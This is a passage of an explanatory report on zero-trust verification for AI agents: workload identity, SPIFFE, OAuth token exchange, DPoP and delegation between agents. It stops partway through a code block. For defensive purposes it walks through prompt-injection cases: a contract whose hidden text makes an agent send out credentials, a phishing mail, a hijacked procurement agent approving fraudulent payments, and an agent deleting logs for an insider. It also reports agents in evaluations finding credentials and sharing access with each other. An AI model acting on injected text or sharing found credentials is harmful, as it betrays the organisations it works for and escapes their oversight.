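# Zero-trust verification for AI agents: identity, supply chain, tools, policy, coordination and detection

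## What does zero trust ask of an AI agent?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security in which an organisation checks every request for access, even if the request comes from inside its own network or the same request was approved before. Security engineers developed the approach for employees, laptops and ordinary programs. Organisations now give much the same access to AI agents, in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, with limited human involvement in each step. An agent may read a company's mail, change its records and approve its payments.

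Most of the older checks apply to agents too, but they provide less assurance than they used to, because an agent with a genuine identity and genuine permissions can still follow an outsider's instructions.

US agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI" in new official documents under the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

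### One request, from instruction to action

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance describes an agent by its parts. The central part is a model, usually a large language model, which reads and produces text. The agent can call software tools, such as a database search, a mail program or a payment system. Many agents find and call their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent also has external data to read (documents, web pages, search results), a memory that keeps notes from one step or task to the next, and a planning routine.

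*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together as a loop. The agent observes the current state, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory with the result. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to renew a supplier's contract if the price has not gone up. A program that surrounds the model assembles one long text: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's message, descriptions of the available tools, and any stored notes that seem relevant. The model responds to this text by naming a tool and its inputs, say a search of the contract archive. The model cannot open the archive itself, so the surrounding program does, presenting a credential (a secret or signed document that proves who a program is or what it may do). The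 program adds the retrieved contract to the text and runs the model again to get the next step, perhaps a comparison of prices, then a letter to the supplier, then the renewal. The agent may have sent dozens of requests to other systems to carry out the employee's one instruction, and the employee chose none of them individually.

A defender can place a check between the model's output and the program's action. The single long text is more useful to an attacker, because it combines the contract, which the supplier wrote, with the employee's instruction.

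### Zero trust before agents

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, is still the base document, and the six agencies were still referring readers to it in 2026. It argues against an older approach to defence that guarded the edge of the network with firewalls and gave anyone who had logged in broad access inside. An intruder who got past the edge could then move from machine to machine with little in the way. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, had publicised the case against relying on network location in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named the idea zero trust.

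Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already inside the network. A request's network location is therefore no reason to trust it, and a request from the head office must meet the same requirements as one from anywhere else. For the same reason, the organisation should decide on access one session at a time. It evaluates the requester before opening a session with a particular resource, grants only the access that the task needs (least privilege), and does not treat admission to one resource as a reason for admission to another. The evaluation need only have happened "sometime recently", however, and Rose and colleagues leave it to each organisation's policy when to check again during a session.

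In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request. It checks the requester's identity against the organisation's rules, and can also use the condition of the device, the time of day and the requester's past behaviour. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and carries out the decision. It opens the connection, monitors it, and closes it when the decision point withdraws its approval.

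Rose and colleagues use an airport as an example. Passengers pass one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted, whatever they do there. Their approach would shrink that area by moving the checks as close as possible to whatever needs protecting, which in an airport would mean something like a check at every gate.

An agent reaches most of what needs protecting through its tools, so the obvious place for an enforcement point is between the agent and the tools. *The Agent Identity Problem*, Valenzuela's post for the security training organisation SANS, proposes a proxy there that authenticates and authorises every action. The six agencies recommend checking each request at a central policy decision point and requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. They reason that if an organisation checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker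 who arrives later can use the stale "allow" decision.

### What agents change

Much of access control relies on ordinary programs being predictable. Valenzuela describes the account behind a conventional automated service as usually having one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls. Whoever writes the policy can list what the program needs and refuse the rest. An agent chooses its actions at run time. Its instructions may be broad, and the same prompt can lead to different actions on different days, so nobody can write the complete list in advance. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the institute's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, describes agents that try several routes to a goal, use unexpected data or tools, and may exploit a vulnerability or pick up a forgotten credential. Granting an agent broad access is easy, but it defeats least privilege from the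 start.

The long text that the model works from creates a different problem, because a language model can't reliably separate instructions from data. A well-written conventional program keeps the two apart, but in a language model a sentence inside a document can have the effect of a command. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow an outsider's instructions. The six agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. Valenzuela's example is a supplier's contract with hidden instructions. When an employee asks for a summary, the agent reads the contract, collects whatever credentials it can see and sends them to an outside address, while still giving the employee a good summary.

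Prompt injection is one way to produce a confused deputy, an older problem in which a program is induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Another scenario from the six agencies involves a confused deputy but no hidden text. A company gives an agent broad write access to its machines so that it can install software updates. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. The insider isn't allowed to delete the logs, but the system checks only the agent's permission.

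Rose and colleagues described much the same hazard in 2020 in software that manages network security. They warned that an attacker might trick such software into granting access or carrying out a task. They also warned that the software might face weaker authentication checks than a human administrator, such as needing only a simple key where a person would need a second proof of identity. They described how these programs should authenticate themselves as an open issue.

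Speed matters too. A session long enough for a person to open a few files may be long enough for an agent to copy the whole archive, so a recent check offers less protection than it did with human users. The usual suggestion is to have a person approve each important step, but NIST warns that this becomes less effective with repetition. People who get constant requests for approval learn to click "allow" without reading, much as people under a flood of login prompts eventually accept a false one. Human approval therefore cannot be the routine check on everything an agent does, though it is still worth having for a few actions with serious consequences.

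The most basic check in zero trust is who is making a request, and it gives the wrong answer when an agent uses a person's credentials. NIST describes people giving agents their own passwords and keys, or running agents on their own computers under their own accounts. The service receiving the request may be unable to tell the agent from the person. The agent can reach everything the person can, whether or not the task requires it, and the log attributes the agent's actions to the person.

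NIST argues that many of these are identity problems organisations have had for decades, and that existing standards already provide much of the remedy. That seems right for shared passwords and excessive access, but it is less convincing for prompt injection, since a standard for identifying programs does not affect what a supplier writes in a contract. NIST does acknowledge that agents also bring security problems of their own, and that safeguards inside the model are not yet enough to solve them.

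### The procurement agent

The six agencies describe a scenario in which most of these weaknesses occur together. The scenario is hypothetical, but none of its steps is unusual.

An organisation sets up an agent to handle purchasing approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and the contract store, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and stop questioning them. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation had rated as low risk. Through that tool, the attacker gains all the agent's privileges and uses carefully worded requests to get it to change contracts and approve payments that normal users can't access. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action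 happens under a trusted agent's identity, so the organisation is slow to notice.

The low-risk rating may have been accurate for the tool alone, but the organisation missed that the tool fed an agent with access to the payment system. The damage an attacker could do through the tool therefore depended on the agent's privileges.

The scenario suggests six questions for anyone who runs such an agent:

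1. The attacker's requests went out under the procurement agent's name, so which agent is asking, for whom, and with how much of that party's authority?
2. Nobody in the scenario tampers with the agent itself, but somebody could: where did its model, its code and its add-on instructions come from, and has anyone altered them since?
3. Is each tool that the agent calls still the tool that the organisation approved?
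4. What, outside the model, stops a forbidden action at the moment when the agent attempts it?
5. Before another agent relies on this one's output, what should it check?
6. If the logs look normal, how does anybody find out that something is wrong, and how quickly can they stop it?

These questions overlap, and the division between them is one of convenience. A compromised tool is a problem of both supply and connection, and a permission that nobody withdrew is a problem of both authority and response. Published frameworks divide the field differently. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The security non-profit OWASP lists ten threats to agents, eight of which Valenzuela regards as fundamentally failures of identity and authorisation. Al-Refai and colleagues, who write about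 power grids, vehicles and other critical systems, use five dimensions of trustworthiness, one of which covers both security and privacy.

### What "verified" can mean

Calling a request "verified" may mean that the requester is who it claims to be, that the organisation's rules permit the request, or that the action is what the agent's principal (the person or organisation it acts for) wanted. People easily confuse these meanings, and the confusion does real harm when agents are involved.

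In the procurement case, the payment system could have correctly confirmed that a fraudulent payment request came from the procurement agent and that the agent was allowed to approve payments. Nobody at the organisation wanted the payment, but the logs looked legitimate because they were accurate about identity and permission.

Rose and colleagues apply zero trust to two basic areas, authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what that party may do), which are the two things the payment system could have confirmed. They do not claim that these checks establish the requester's intent. In their example, a human resources employee with valid credentials and a company laptop may still be able to get into the staff database for bad reasons. Zero trust keeps that employee out of systems the job does not involve, and a decision point that considers past behaviour may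 detect an odd pattern. Both measures limit the damage but do not establish what the employee intends.

Limiting an agent's permissions can address part of the problem of intent. Valenzuela suggests listing exactly which actions an agent may take before it starts work, and having the enforcement point block everything else. An agent whose job is to read documents, draft replies and return summaries does not need to send credentials to an outside address, so that action would be blocked. The block works whatever instructions the agent has absorbed, so nobody has to detect the injected text. Narrower access would also have helped in the procurement case, because the attacker would have inherited fewer permissions.

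It would not have helped with everything, because approving payments is the procurement agent's job. Any permissions that let the agent do that job would also allow a fraudulent payment of an ordinary size to an existing supplier. Valenzuela calls intent "the new attack surface", which is slightly too strong, because dishonest employees have always been able to misuse valid access. But the attack now takes less effort. To use an employee's access, an attacker has to recruit the employee or steal a credential, whereas a paragraph in a document that an agent was going to read anyway may be enough to make the agent act for the attacker.

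## How can a service verify which agent is calling?

When the procurement agent asks the payment system to release a payment, the system has little besides the credential sent with the request to identify the caller. What an investigator can later learn from the log also depends on that credential, but the credentials that organisations most readily give to agents are poor evidence of who made a request.

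### Borrowed logins, shared accounts and long-lived keys

If an agent uses an employee's login, the log shows only the employee's name. Some organisations instead create a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, and let several agents use it. This distinguishes the agents from staff but not from one another. If five agents share the account "purchasing-automation" and one changes a supplier's bank details, the log shows only the account's name. An investigator might narrow down the list using network addresses and timing, but these provide few clues when the agents run in the same data centre at the same hour.

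An API key is a long random string that a service issues and accepts in place of a login. NIST points out that the key does not prove identity, because any person or program that has it can call the service. The log entry is the same whether the caller was the agent, a developer running a test or a thief. Keys also tend to give access to everything the service offers, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs.

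In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues that every agent should have its own identity and never use a borrowed login. An agent that sorts customer-support tickets works for the business as a whole, so it should run under its own identity, with permission to read the queue and to write only routing and labels. An agent that changes infrastructure at an engineer's request is acting by delegation, so it should run under its own identity with the engineer's identity attached to each request. NIST takes much the same position.

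Giving each agent its own API key would fix the shared log entries, but the keys could still be stolen. Someone also has to get each key to its agent, usually by putting it in a file, and anyone who can read that file can then pose as the agent.

### How a program gets an identity without a password

Engineers who run large numbers of short-lived programs faced this problem before AI agents existed. They responded by giving each running program its own identity, called a workload identity, separate from any person's. The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is a set of open specifications for such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, names the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

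The program does not need a secret to start with. The platform that runs it looks at the program and vouches for it, a step known as attestation. With SPIRE, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule in advance. It might give the name "procurement-agent" to any program that runs from a particular software image, under a particular account, in a particular group of machines.
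2. Each machine runs a small helper program, which has to establish that the machine itself is genuine. It can do so with a signed document from the cloud provider or with a security chip in the hardware. (SPIRE calls this helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
3. The procurement agent starts up and asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is making the request, collects details such as its account and software image, and compares them with the administrator's rules.
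4. If a rule matches, the helper creates a pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public. The central SPIRE server signs a document that links the public key to the agent's name and carries an expiry time.
5. The helper gets a fresh document before the old one expires, so nobody has to renew anything by hand.

The document in step 4 is an X.509 certificate, the format websites also use. SPIFFE also allows a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text containing the agent's name, an expiry time and the intended recipient. The JWT is convenient when a request passes through intermediaries, but it gives weaker protection against theft.

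With a certificate, the agent and the payment system can authenticate each other by mutual TLS. Both sides present a certificate, whereas on an ordinary secure web connection only the website does. Each side also uses its private key to sign data unique to that connection. The payment system checks the agent's signature against the public key in the agent's certificate, and checks that an issuer it accepts signed the certificate. The private key never crosses the network, and a recording of the exchange cannot be used to open another connection. The payment system can then log the caller as "procurement-agent" with some confidence.

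How far a service can trust an attested identity depends on the platform. An intruder who takes over the SPIRE server can create an identity for anything, and one with full control of a machine can usually obtain the identity of any program that runs there. Attestation also has less information to distinguish an agent from an employee when the agent runs on the employee's laptop under the employee's account, because the operating system reports the same owner for both. NIST says local agents make a central register of identities hard to maintain, and suggests running these agents inside a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

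### Agyn, a platform that issues a certificate at start-up

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform with much of this built in. When a user sends a message to an agent, a component called the orchestrator checks whether an instance of that agent is already running for the conversation. If not, the orchestrator requests a new network identity, starts a container for the agent and reattaches the files from earlier sessions. The new instance gets its own X.509 certificate.

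The agent then connects to the platform's services by mutual TLS, so the platform verifies the agent's identity before any application code runs. A gateway reads the identity from the connection and passes it to the services behind it. By default an agent can reach nothing, and policies open only the services it needs. After five idle minutes (the default), the orchestrator stops the container and deletes the identity. The files and conversation history remain, and the next message starts a new instance with the same history and a new certificate.

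An old certificate from Agyn is therefore of little use to a thief. The design is weaker on attestation. The orchestrator requests an identity because it is about to start an agent, and Benkovich and Valkov describe no separate check of what is running inside the container. The services behind the gateway also depend on it to report the caller correctly.

Benkovich and Valkov, who work for the company that makes Agyn, claim that even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services". Their evaluation is a table comparing Agyn with four rival platforms, in which only Agyn has every feature. They report no attack on the system, and the table uses the same symbol for "partial support" and "unknown". The design looks sensible, but the table is weak evidence that it withstands an attacker.

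### What a thief can do with a stolen token

Many services that agents use don't accept certificates directly. They use OAuth, a standard under which a program obtains an access token that represents a set of permissions and sends the token with each request. Most of these tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. SPIFFE's JWTs are also bearer tokens.

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent that many companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce. According to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, the attackers used the tokens to take data from more than 700 organisations, then searched it for more credentials. Kovalsky, who works for a security vendor, concludes that Drift's access was too broad. That seems right, but another problem was that the tokens worked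 for callers other than Drift.

A service can prevent this by requiring proof that the caller holds a particular private key. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The agent's program creates a key pair and uses it when it asks for a token, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every later request, the program sends the token and a small, freshly signed proof that covers the type of request, the address, the time and the token. The service checks the signature and refuses the request if the key doesn't match the fingerprint.

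Mutual TLS can do the same job. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the agent's certificate into the token, and the service compares it with the certificate on the current connection. This is simpler for a program that already has a certificate, but harder to set up when a proxy ends the secure connection before the request reaches the service. DPoP works better with proxies because the proof is sent inside the request.

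Limiting a token's lifetime is a separate protection, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that a thief copies a credential at the moment of issue and nobody notices the theft:

| What the thief copies | Longest time the copy works on another machine |
|---|---|
| API key valid for 90 days | 129,600 minutes |
| Bearer token valid for 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The same token, together with a refresh token valid for 90 days | 129,600 minutes |
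| 10-minute token that also requires a private key, which the thief lacks | 0 minutes |

A ten-minute token can be misused for 1/12,960 as long as a 90-day API key. A credential stolen at a random point in its life has half its lifetime left on average, which is 45 days for the key and five minutes for the token, so the ratio stays the same. The token's advantage is larger for accidental leaks, because a credential may sit in a log file for some time before anyone finds it. If someone finds both credentials a week after they were issued, the key still has 83 days left, but the token has expired.

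Ten minutes may still be long enough for a prepared thief to copy the whole contract archive, because a script that sends ten requests a second can send 6,000 before the token expires.

A refresh token is a credential that a program uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Thakker warns in the Help Net Security interview that a refresh token stored beside a short-lived token is effectively a long-lived secret. If the issuer accepts the refresh token without further proof, as assumed in the table, a thief can keep getting new access tokens for 90 days, so the short lifetime of each one achieves very little.

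The zero in the last row applies only to copies. An intruder who controls the agent's own machine can often use the private key without copying it, or make the agent's program sign requests, for as long as the intrusion lasts. A security chip can stop the intruder from copying the key, but it will still sign whatever the machine sends it.

Agents can also pass credentials to one another. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that OpenAI agents, during cybersecurity evaluations, found working credentials for the AI platform Hugging Face and shared access information with one another. An independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR found that around 700 agents took part in the attack that followed. Copied credentials would have been useless to them if the service had used token binding to require a private key that the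 credentials' owner kept elsewhere. But the agents also exploited software vulnerabilities, which token binding does not address.

Another approach is to keep credentials away from the agent. A proxy can receive the agent's request, verify the agent's identity, attach a short-lived credential and forward the request. Thakker regards this as the only way to keep a key from the agent when a service accepts nothing but static API keys. He warns that if the proxy uses one shared credential for everyone, the service again can't tell from its log which agent called. He also warns that storing secrets on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. This second criticism partly applies to Agyn, which puts secrets in separate containers beside the agent, out of the model's reach. How well those containers resist a break-in depends on how the operator configures the underlying machines.

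### NIST's ten tenets and the unfinished standards

Most of these techniques are older than AI agents, and people disagree about how well they will work for agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls traditional identity systems "fundamentally inadequate" for agents because they were designed for people or static machines, whereas agents are dynamic, interdependent and often short-lived. NIST, however, argues that existing standards are the right foundation.

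NIST has the better case on the narrow question of which program is calling. Workload identity already serves programs that may run for only a few minutes, so it isn't limited to static machines. The objection is stronger when agents act for other people or deal with agents from other organisations, because verifying a program's name settles much less in those cases.

In a February 2026 concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other things, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should be fixed or change with the task, and whether to tie that identity to particular hardware or software. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference audience that the paper drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form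 the basis of AI agents*. More respondents favoured adapting the present standards than replacing them.

The responses fed into ten design principles. Booth (2026) published them on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, with two NIST colleagues and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. An agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for, and should be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to withdraw, and people should be involved in the decision when the stakes are high. The organisation should keep the rules on what an agent may do separate from the agent's own reasoning about what to try. It should also keep a tamper-evident record of the agent's actions that the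 agent can't alter.

The tenets cover more than authentication, and NIST intends organisations to combine them. For example, a confused deputy may have a valid identity, so stopping one also requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy, and deterministic access decisions. How strictly to apply the tenets depends on the risk of the agent's work, its environment, and the data and tools it can access.

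NIST acknowledges that standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. One difficulty, according to its August post, is that a company can issue identities to agents it runs itself, but a shop or bank has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

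NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as soliciting comments, with feedback reviewed on a rolling basis. NIST plans to finish with a practice guide containing example systems it has built in its laboratory from commercial products.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, might bring existing identity and authorization methods together. Its working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) deals with how programs identify themselves as requests pass from one system to another. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and others, combines WIMSE with SPIFFE and OAuth for agents. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* lists revision 03 of the draft as an active individual Internet-Draft. It is a work in progress, not an IETF standard,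 and "individual" means that no working group has adopted it.

A company that adopts the draft now may have to change its systems later. SPIFFE certificates and DPoP are less risky because both have published specifications and don't depend on the draft.

### When is it still the same agent?

Suppose the procurement agent has had the same certificate and permissions for six months. In that time the company has switched it to a newer model, rewritten its standing instructions and connected two more tools, and the agent has built up hundreds of pages of notes. It is still named "procurement-agent". Should the payment system treat it as the same agent that somebody approved six months ago?

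An agent's certificate doesn't establish that its model, instructions and notes are unchanged. SPIRE can check the software image, but the model often runs on another company's servers, and the program may load its instructions and notes only after it starts, so all three can change while the image stays the same. In Agyn, an agent that sits idle for five minutes gets a new certificate with its next message, even if its behaviour hasn't changed. An agent that stays busy keeps its certificate while it reads a malicious document and saves the contents in its files. If an administrator changes the agent's definition, the next instance starts from the new definition with the old files attached.

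The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for cases in which an agent's capabilities change but its level of trust and authorisation does not. Kantara also notes that people can copy agents at scale, which raises the problem of many running programs sharing one identity.

*No AI Agent Without Identity (Part 2)* separates an agent's lasting identity from the identity of each running instance, much as one employee can have two login sessions open at once. The lasting identity holds the permissions, and the instance identity distinguishes one running copy from another. On this view, two agents with the same design may still need different identities. For example, an organisation should not treat a helper in a public chat window and a helper on a developer's workstation as the same agent, because they have different tools and face different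 risks.

DataRobot's *What a first-class agent identity actually is* sets three conditions for using ordinary workload identity as an agent's lasting identity: agents and workloads must match one to one, the organisation must keep a reliable register, and the identity must continue through the agent's life. The first condition fails easily. If one server program hosts ten agents, SPIRE identifies only the program, so all ten share a name unless the developers add another layer. DataRobot sells software for running agents and has a commercial interest in that extra layer, but the conditions are still a useful test.

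None of this establishes how much change is too much, and there may be no general answer, because organisations want two different things from an identity. They want a lasting name for accountability, so that an investigator can trace the agent's actions across six months, but for permissions they want to notice when the agent they approved has become something else. Similarly, when a clerk changes jobs within a bank, she can keep her staff number while the bank changes which doors her badge opens.

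A similar approach would work for much of an agent. The organisation could keep the agent's name the same, record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with each running instance, and review the permissions when any of those change. This is harder if the supplier updates the model without changing the model's name, so the organisation would need to ask for a fixed version.

Memory does not fit the scheme because it changes with almost every task, and nobody will review an agent's permissions each time it takes a note. It is probably better to treat the agent's notes like any other document it reads, which an outsider may have influenced, and to set permissions assuming that some of them are bad.

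### A hijacked agent still passes

Suppose that hidden instructions in a supplier's contract lead the procurement agent to request a fraudulent payment. The software image has not changed, so attestation succeeds. The certificate has not expired, the mutual TLS connection opens normally, and the agent's own program signs the DPoP proof with the right key. The payment system correctly identifies the procurement agent as the caller.

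Checking more often doesn't help with this, because the agent would pass every time. Fresh proof before every privileged call is still worth requiring, because it stops an attacker who has only an old session or a stolen token. Some zero-trust systems also watch for signs of trouble during a session, but Kovalsky says their makers tuned them to human signals such as location, device condition and behaviour. An agent running on its usual server with its usual certificate would look normal on location and device condition, and its behaviour varies too much to judge easily.

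Credential proxies have the same weakness. Thakker calls a proxy that attaches credentials to any request an agent makes "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". A hijacked agent can use a payment system without learning its key, because the proxy supplies the key. Thakker would therefore limit the proxy to a list of permitted destinations and to the least privilege each agent needs.

Good authentication still helps the company respond to the fraudulent payment. The log identifies the agent and the running instance, so an investigator knows whose inputs to examine, and the company can withdraw that agent's access without shutting down the others.

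## How can an agent prove whose authority it is using, and how much of it?

A certificate identifies the procurement agent to the payment system, but not the person who asked for the payment. An intern and the finance director can both message the agent, and it will connect with the same certificate for either of them. Before it pays, the system also needs to check whose authority the agent is using and what limits that person or the company has set.

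### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates an employee when it uses the employee's login or a token that contains only the employee's name. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and each request identifies both the employee who granted the authority and the agent using it.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth, describes impersonation by agents as widespread in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026). Its members report that private equity firms have AI assistants that research acquisitions while logged in as partners, and that insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. The reports give no names or counts, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. They do show how it causes harm, because an auditor who checks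 the log to see whether a qualified adjuster decided a claim will get the wrong answer.

The foundation's earlier and longer paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), argues that delegation should replace impersonation. It notes that this is hard for agents that operate a web browser as a person would, clicking through pages in the user's logged-in session. The website receives ordinary clicks from that session, with no obvious place to identify the agent.

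### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Agents that call a service directly can use token exchange (RFC 8693), a standard OAuth procedure since 2020. Suppose an employee asks the procurement agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,200.

1. The employee logs in through the company's identity provider, the system that handles staff logins. The agent's application receives a signed token that identifies her.
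2. The agent sends this token to the company's authorisation server, which issues access tokens. It adds its own credential, and states which system it wants to reach and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both credentials, looks up what the employee and the agent may each do, and decides whether this agent may act for this employee.
4. If the answer is yes, the server issues a new token that only the payment system should accept.
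5. The agent presents the new token, and the payment system checks the signature and the fields before it acts.

A simplified version of the new token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "employee-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "procurement-agent" },
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
  "iat": 1793000000,
  "exp": 1793000600
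}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the employee whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the payment system, so the contract archive should refuse this token. The scope lists the permitted kinds of action. The last two fields are the issue and expiry times in seconds, ten minutes apart. If the agent were impersonating the employee, the token would have no `act` field, and the payment system would record a payment by employee 4417.

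Token exchange does not guarantee a narrower token. The server decides what authority the token carries, and a careless configuration can give the agent all of the employee's permissions. In step 3, checking that both credentials are genuine is also not enough. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) warns that a program could combine a valid user token with an unrelated agent's credential and obtain more authority than that agent should have. The server therefore needs its own record of which agents may act for which people.

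### Why the requester's permissions matter

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an insider outside the IT group gets an update agent to install a security patch and delete firewall logs. The agent can do this because the system checks only the agent's permissions.

With a delegated token, the service that holds the logs could look up the employee in the `sub` field, see that the employee has no right to delete anything, and refuse. The general rule is to allow an action only if the agent's permissions, the requester's permissions and the limits of the task all cover it. The six agencies do not state this rule, but their scenario suggests it. They do recommend checking callers against user or agent groups, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

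Applied literally, though, the rule would also block the patch. An employee outside the IT group presumably can't install software on every company machine, and people often use an agent because it can do something they can't. So the company needs a separate list of what each group may ask the agent to do. Any employee might be able to request an approved patch, while only IT administrators could request a change to the logs. Each entry grants real power, and it should cover a specific operation ("install this approved patch") rather than the file access that the operation uses.

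Intersecting permissions helps less when the requester has broad permissions. If the finance director asks for a summary of a contract that contains hidden instructions to make a payment, both the director and the agent may have the right to make it. Protection then has to come from limiting the agent's token to the task, because a token for reading one contract doesn't authorise a payment.

### What existing OAuth handles, and what the extensions add

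South argued in October 2025 that existing OAuth already served agents well inside one organisation, when a user was present and the agent called several tools under a shared login system and rules. It fell short when the agent crossed into another organisation's systems, kept working after the user had gone, acted for several people at once, or passed work to other agents. Most of these gaps remain, although some of the relevant standards have progressed.

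Even in the easy case, an ordinary scope is a crude limit. The label `payments.create` contains no sum and no payee. Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF has published as RFC 9396, add a structured field for such details:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "supplier_payment",
  "supplier": "supplier-0382",
  "max_amount": "4200.00",
  "currency": "GBP"
}]
```

The payment system defines these fields and has to enforce them, so the standard is useful only where the system's developers have built support for it. With that support, a hijacked agent can't use the token to pay a new account. But if the agent copied the supplier and the sum from a forged invoice, the token authorises the fraudulent payment. It would be safer to take them from the employee's own approval or the purchase order in the finance system. The payment system also has to count payments, since otherwise the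 agent could make several payments of £4,200 before the token expires. South suggests limiting some credentials by number of operations, and this token should allow only one payment.

Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grants deal with access to another company's application, such as a contract-signing service run by an outside vendor. In the usual OAuth procedure, the vendor asks the employee to approve the agent's connection, and the company's identity provider has no record of the connection. Parecki and colleagues instead use the identity provider to authorise access, since the vendor already accepts it for staff logins. The agent asks the provider for a signed grant addressed to the vendor's authorisation server, which checks the grant, applies its own rules and issues its own access token.

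The employee sees no approval screen at the vendor because the company has already decided which agents may act for its staff there and with which scopes. This means the company, more than the employee, gives consent. For workplace agents this seems a fair trade, since it spares people repeated prompts and gives administrators one place to block a connection.

The draft is less complete on delegation. In its worked example of an AI agent, the grant contains identifiers for the user and the agent's application, but no `act` field. Parecki and colleagues make that field optional and leave the rules for checking an actor's credential to later extensions. They also caution that the application's identity is no substitute for the actor's, which matters if one application runs many agents. Implementers should also not copy the example's token lifetimes without thinking, since the grant expires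 within minutes but the vendor's access token lasts 24 hours.

The grant is still a working-group draft, in its fourth numbered revision since May 2026. Parecki (2026) told the group's mailing list that month that several implementers were already building parts of it. The grant is a specialised form of a broader draft, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (2026), which describes how to preserve identity and authorisation information when a request moves between organisations.

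Inside a single company, one payment may pass through a gateway, an approval service, a ledger and a link to the bank. If each program authenticates only to the next, the ledger can verify that the approval service called it, but not which employee started the process. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries this information along the whole chain. According to the IETF's call for final comments (2026), the token preserves the user's identity, the calling program's identity and the authorisation context within one trusted domain, so it would not follow the payment to an outside vendor.

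Transaction Tokens are further along than the identity grant. The comment period closed on 10 April 2026, and the working group has since reached consensus on the text. It aims to send the draft in December to the IETF's steering group, which decides on publication. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) would add one field for the agent performing an action and another for the person or system that initiated it. No working group has adopted this proposal.

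### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the procurement agent (A) wants to compare the invoice with the contract before paying. It passes the comparison to an invoice-checking agent (B), which reads the contract in the company's archive (C). B has no reason to make a payment or see any other supplier's contract, so its authority should be much smaller than A's:

| Holder | What it may do | For how long |
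|---|---|---|
| Employee | Read the department's contracts; approve payments up to £10,000 | While she holds the job |
| Procurement agent (A) | Read supplier 0382's contract and invoices; pay that supplier up to £4,200 | 10 minutes |
| Invoice-checking agent (B) | Read supplier 0382's contract | 2 minutes |

To get this result with token exchange, A obtains a token that is addressed to B and covers only the contract. B takes it to the authorisation server, adds its own credential, and receives a token for the archive. The employee is still the subject, and the actor field now contains both agents, with the current one on the outside:

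```
"sub": "employee-4417",
"act": {
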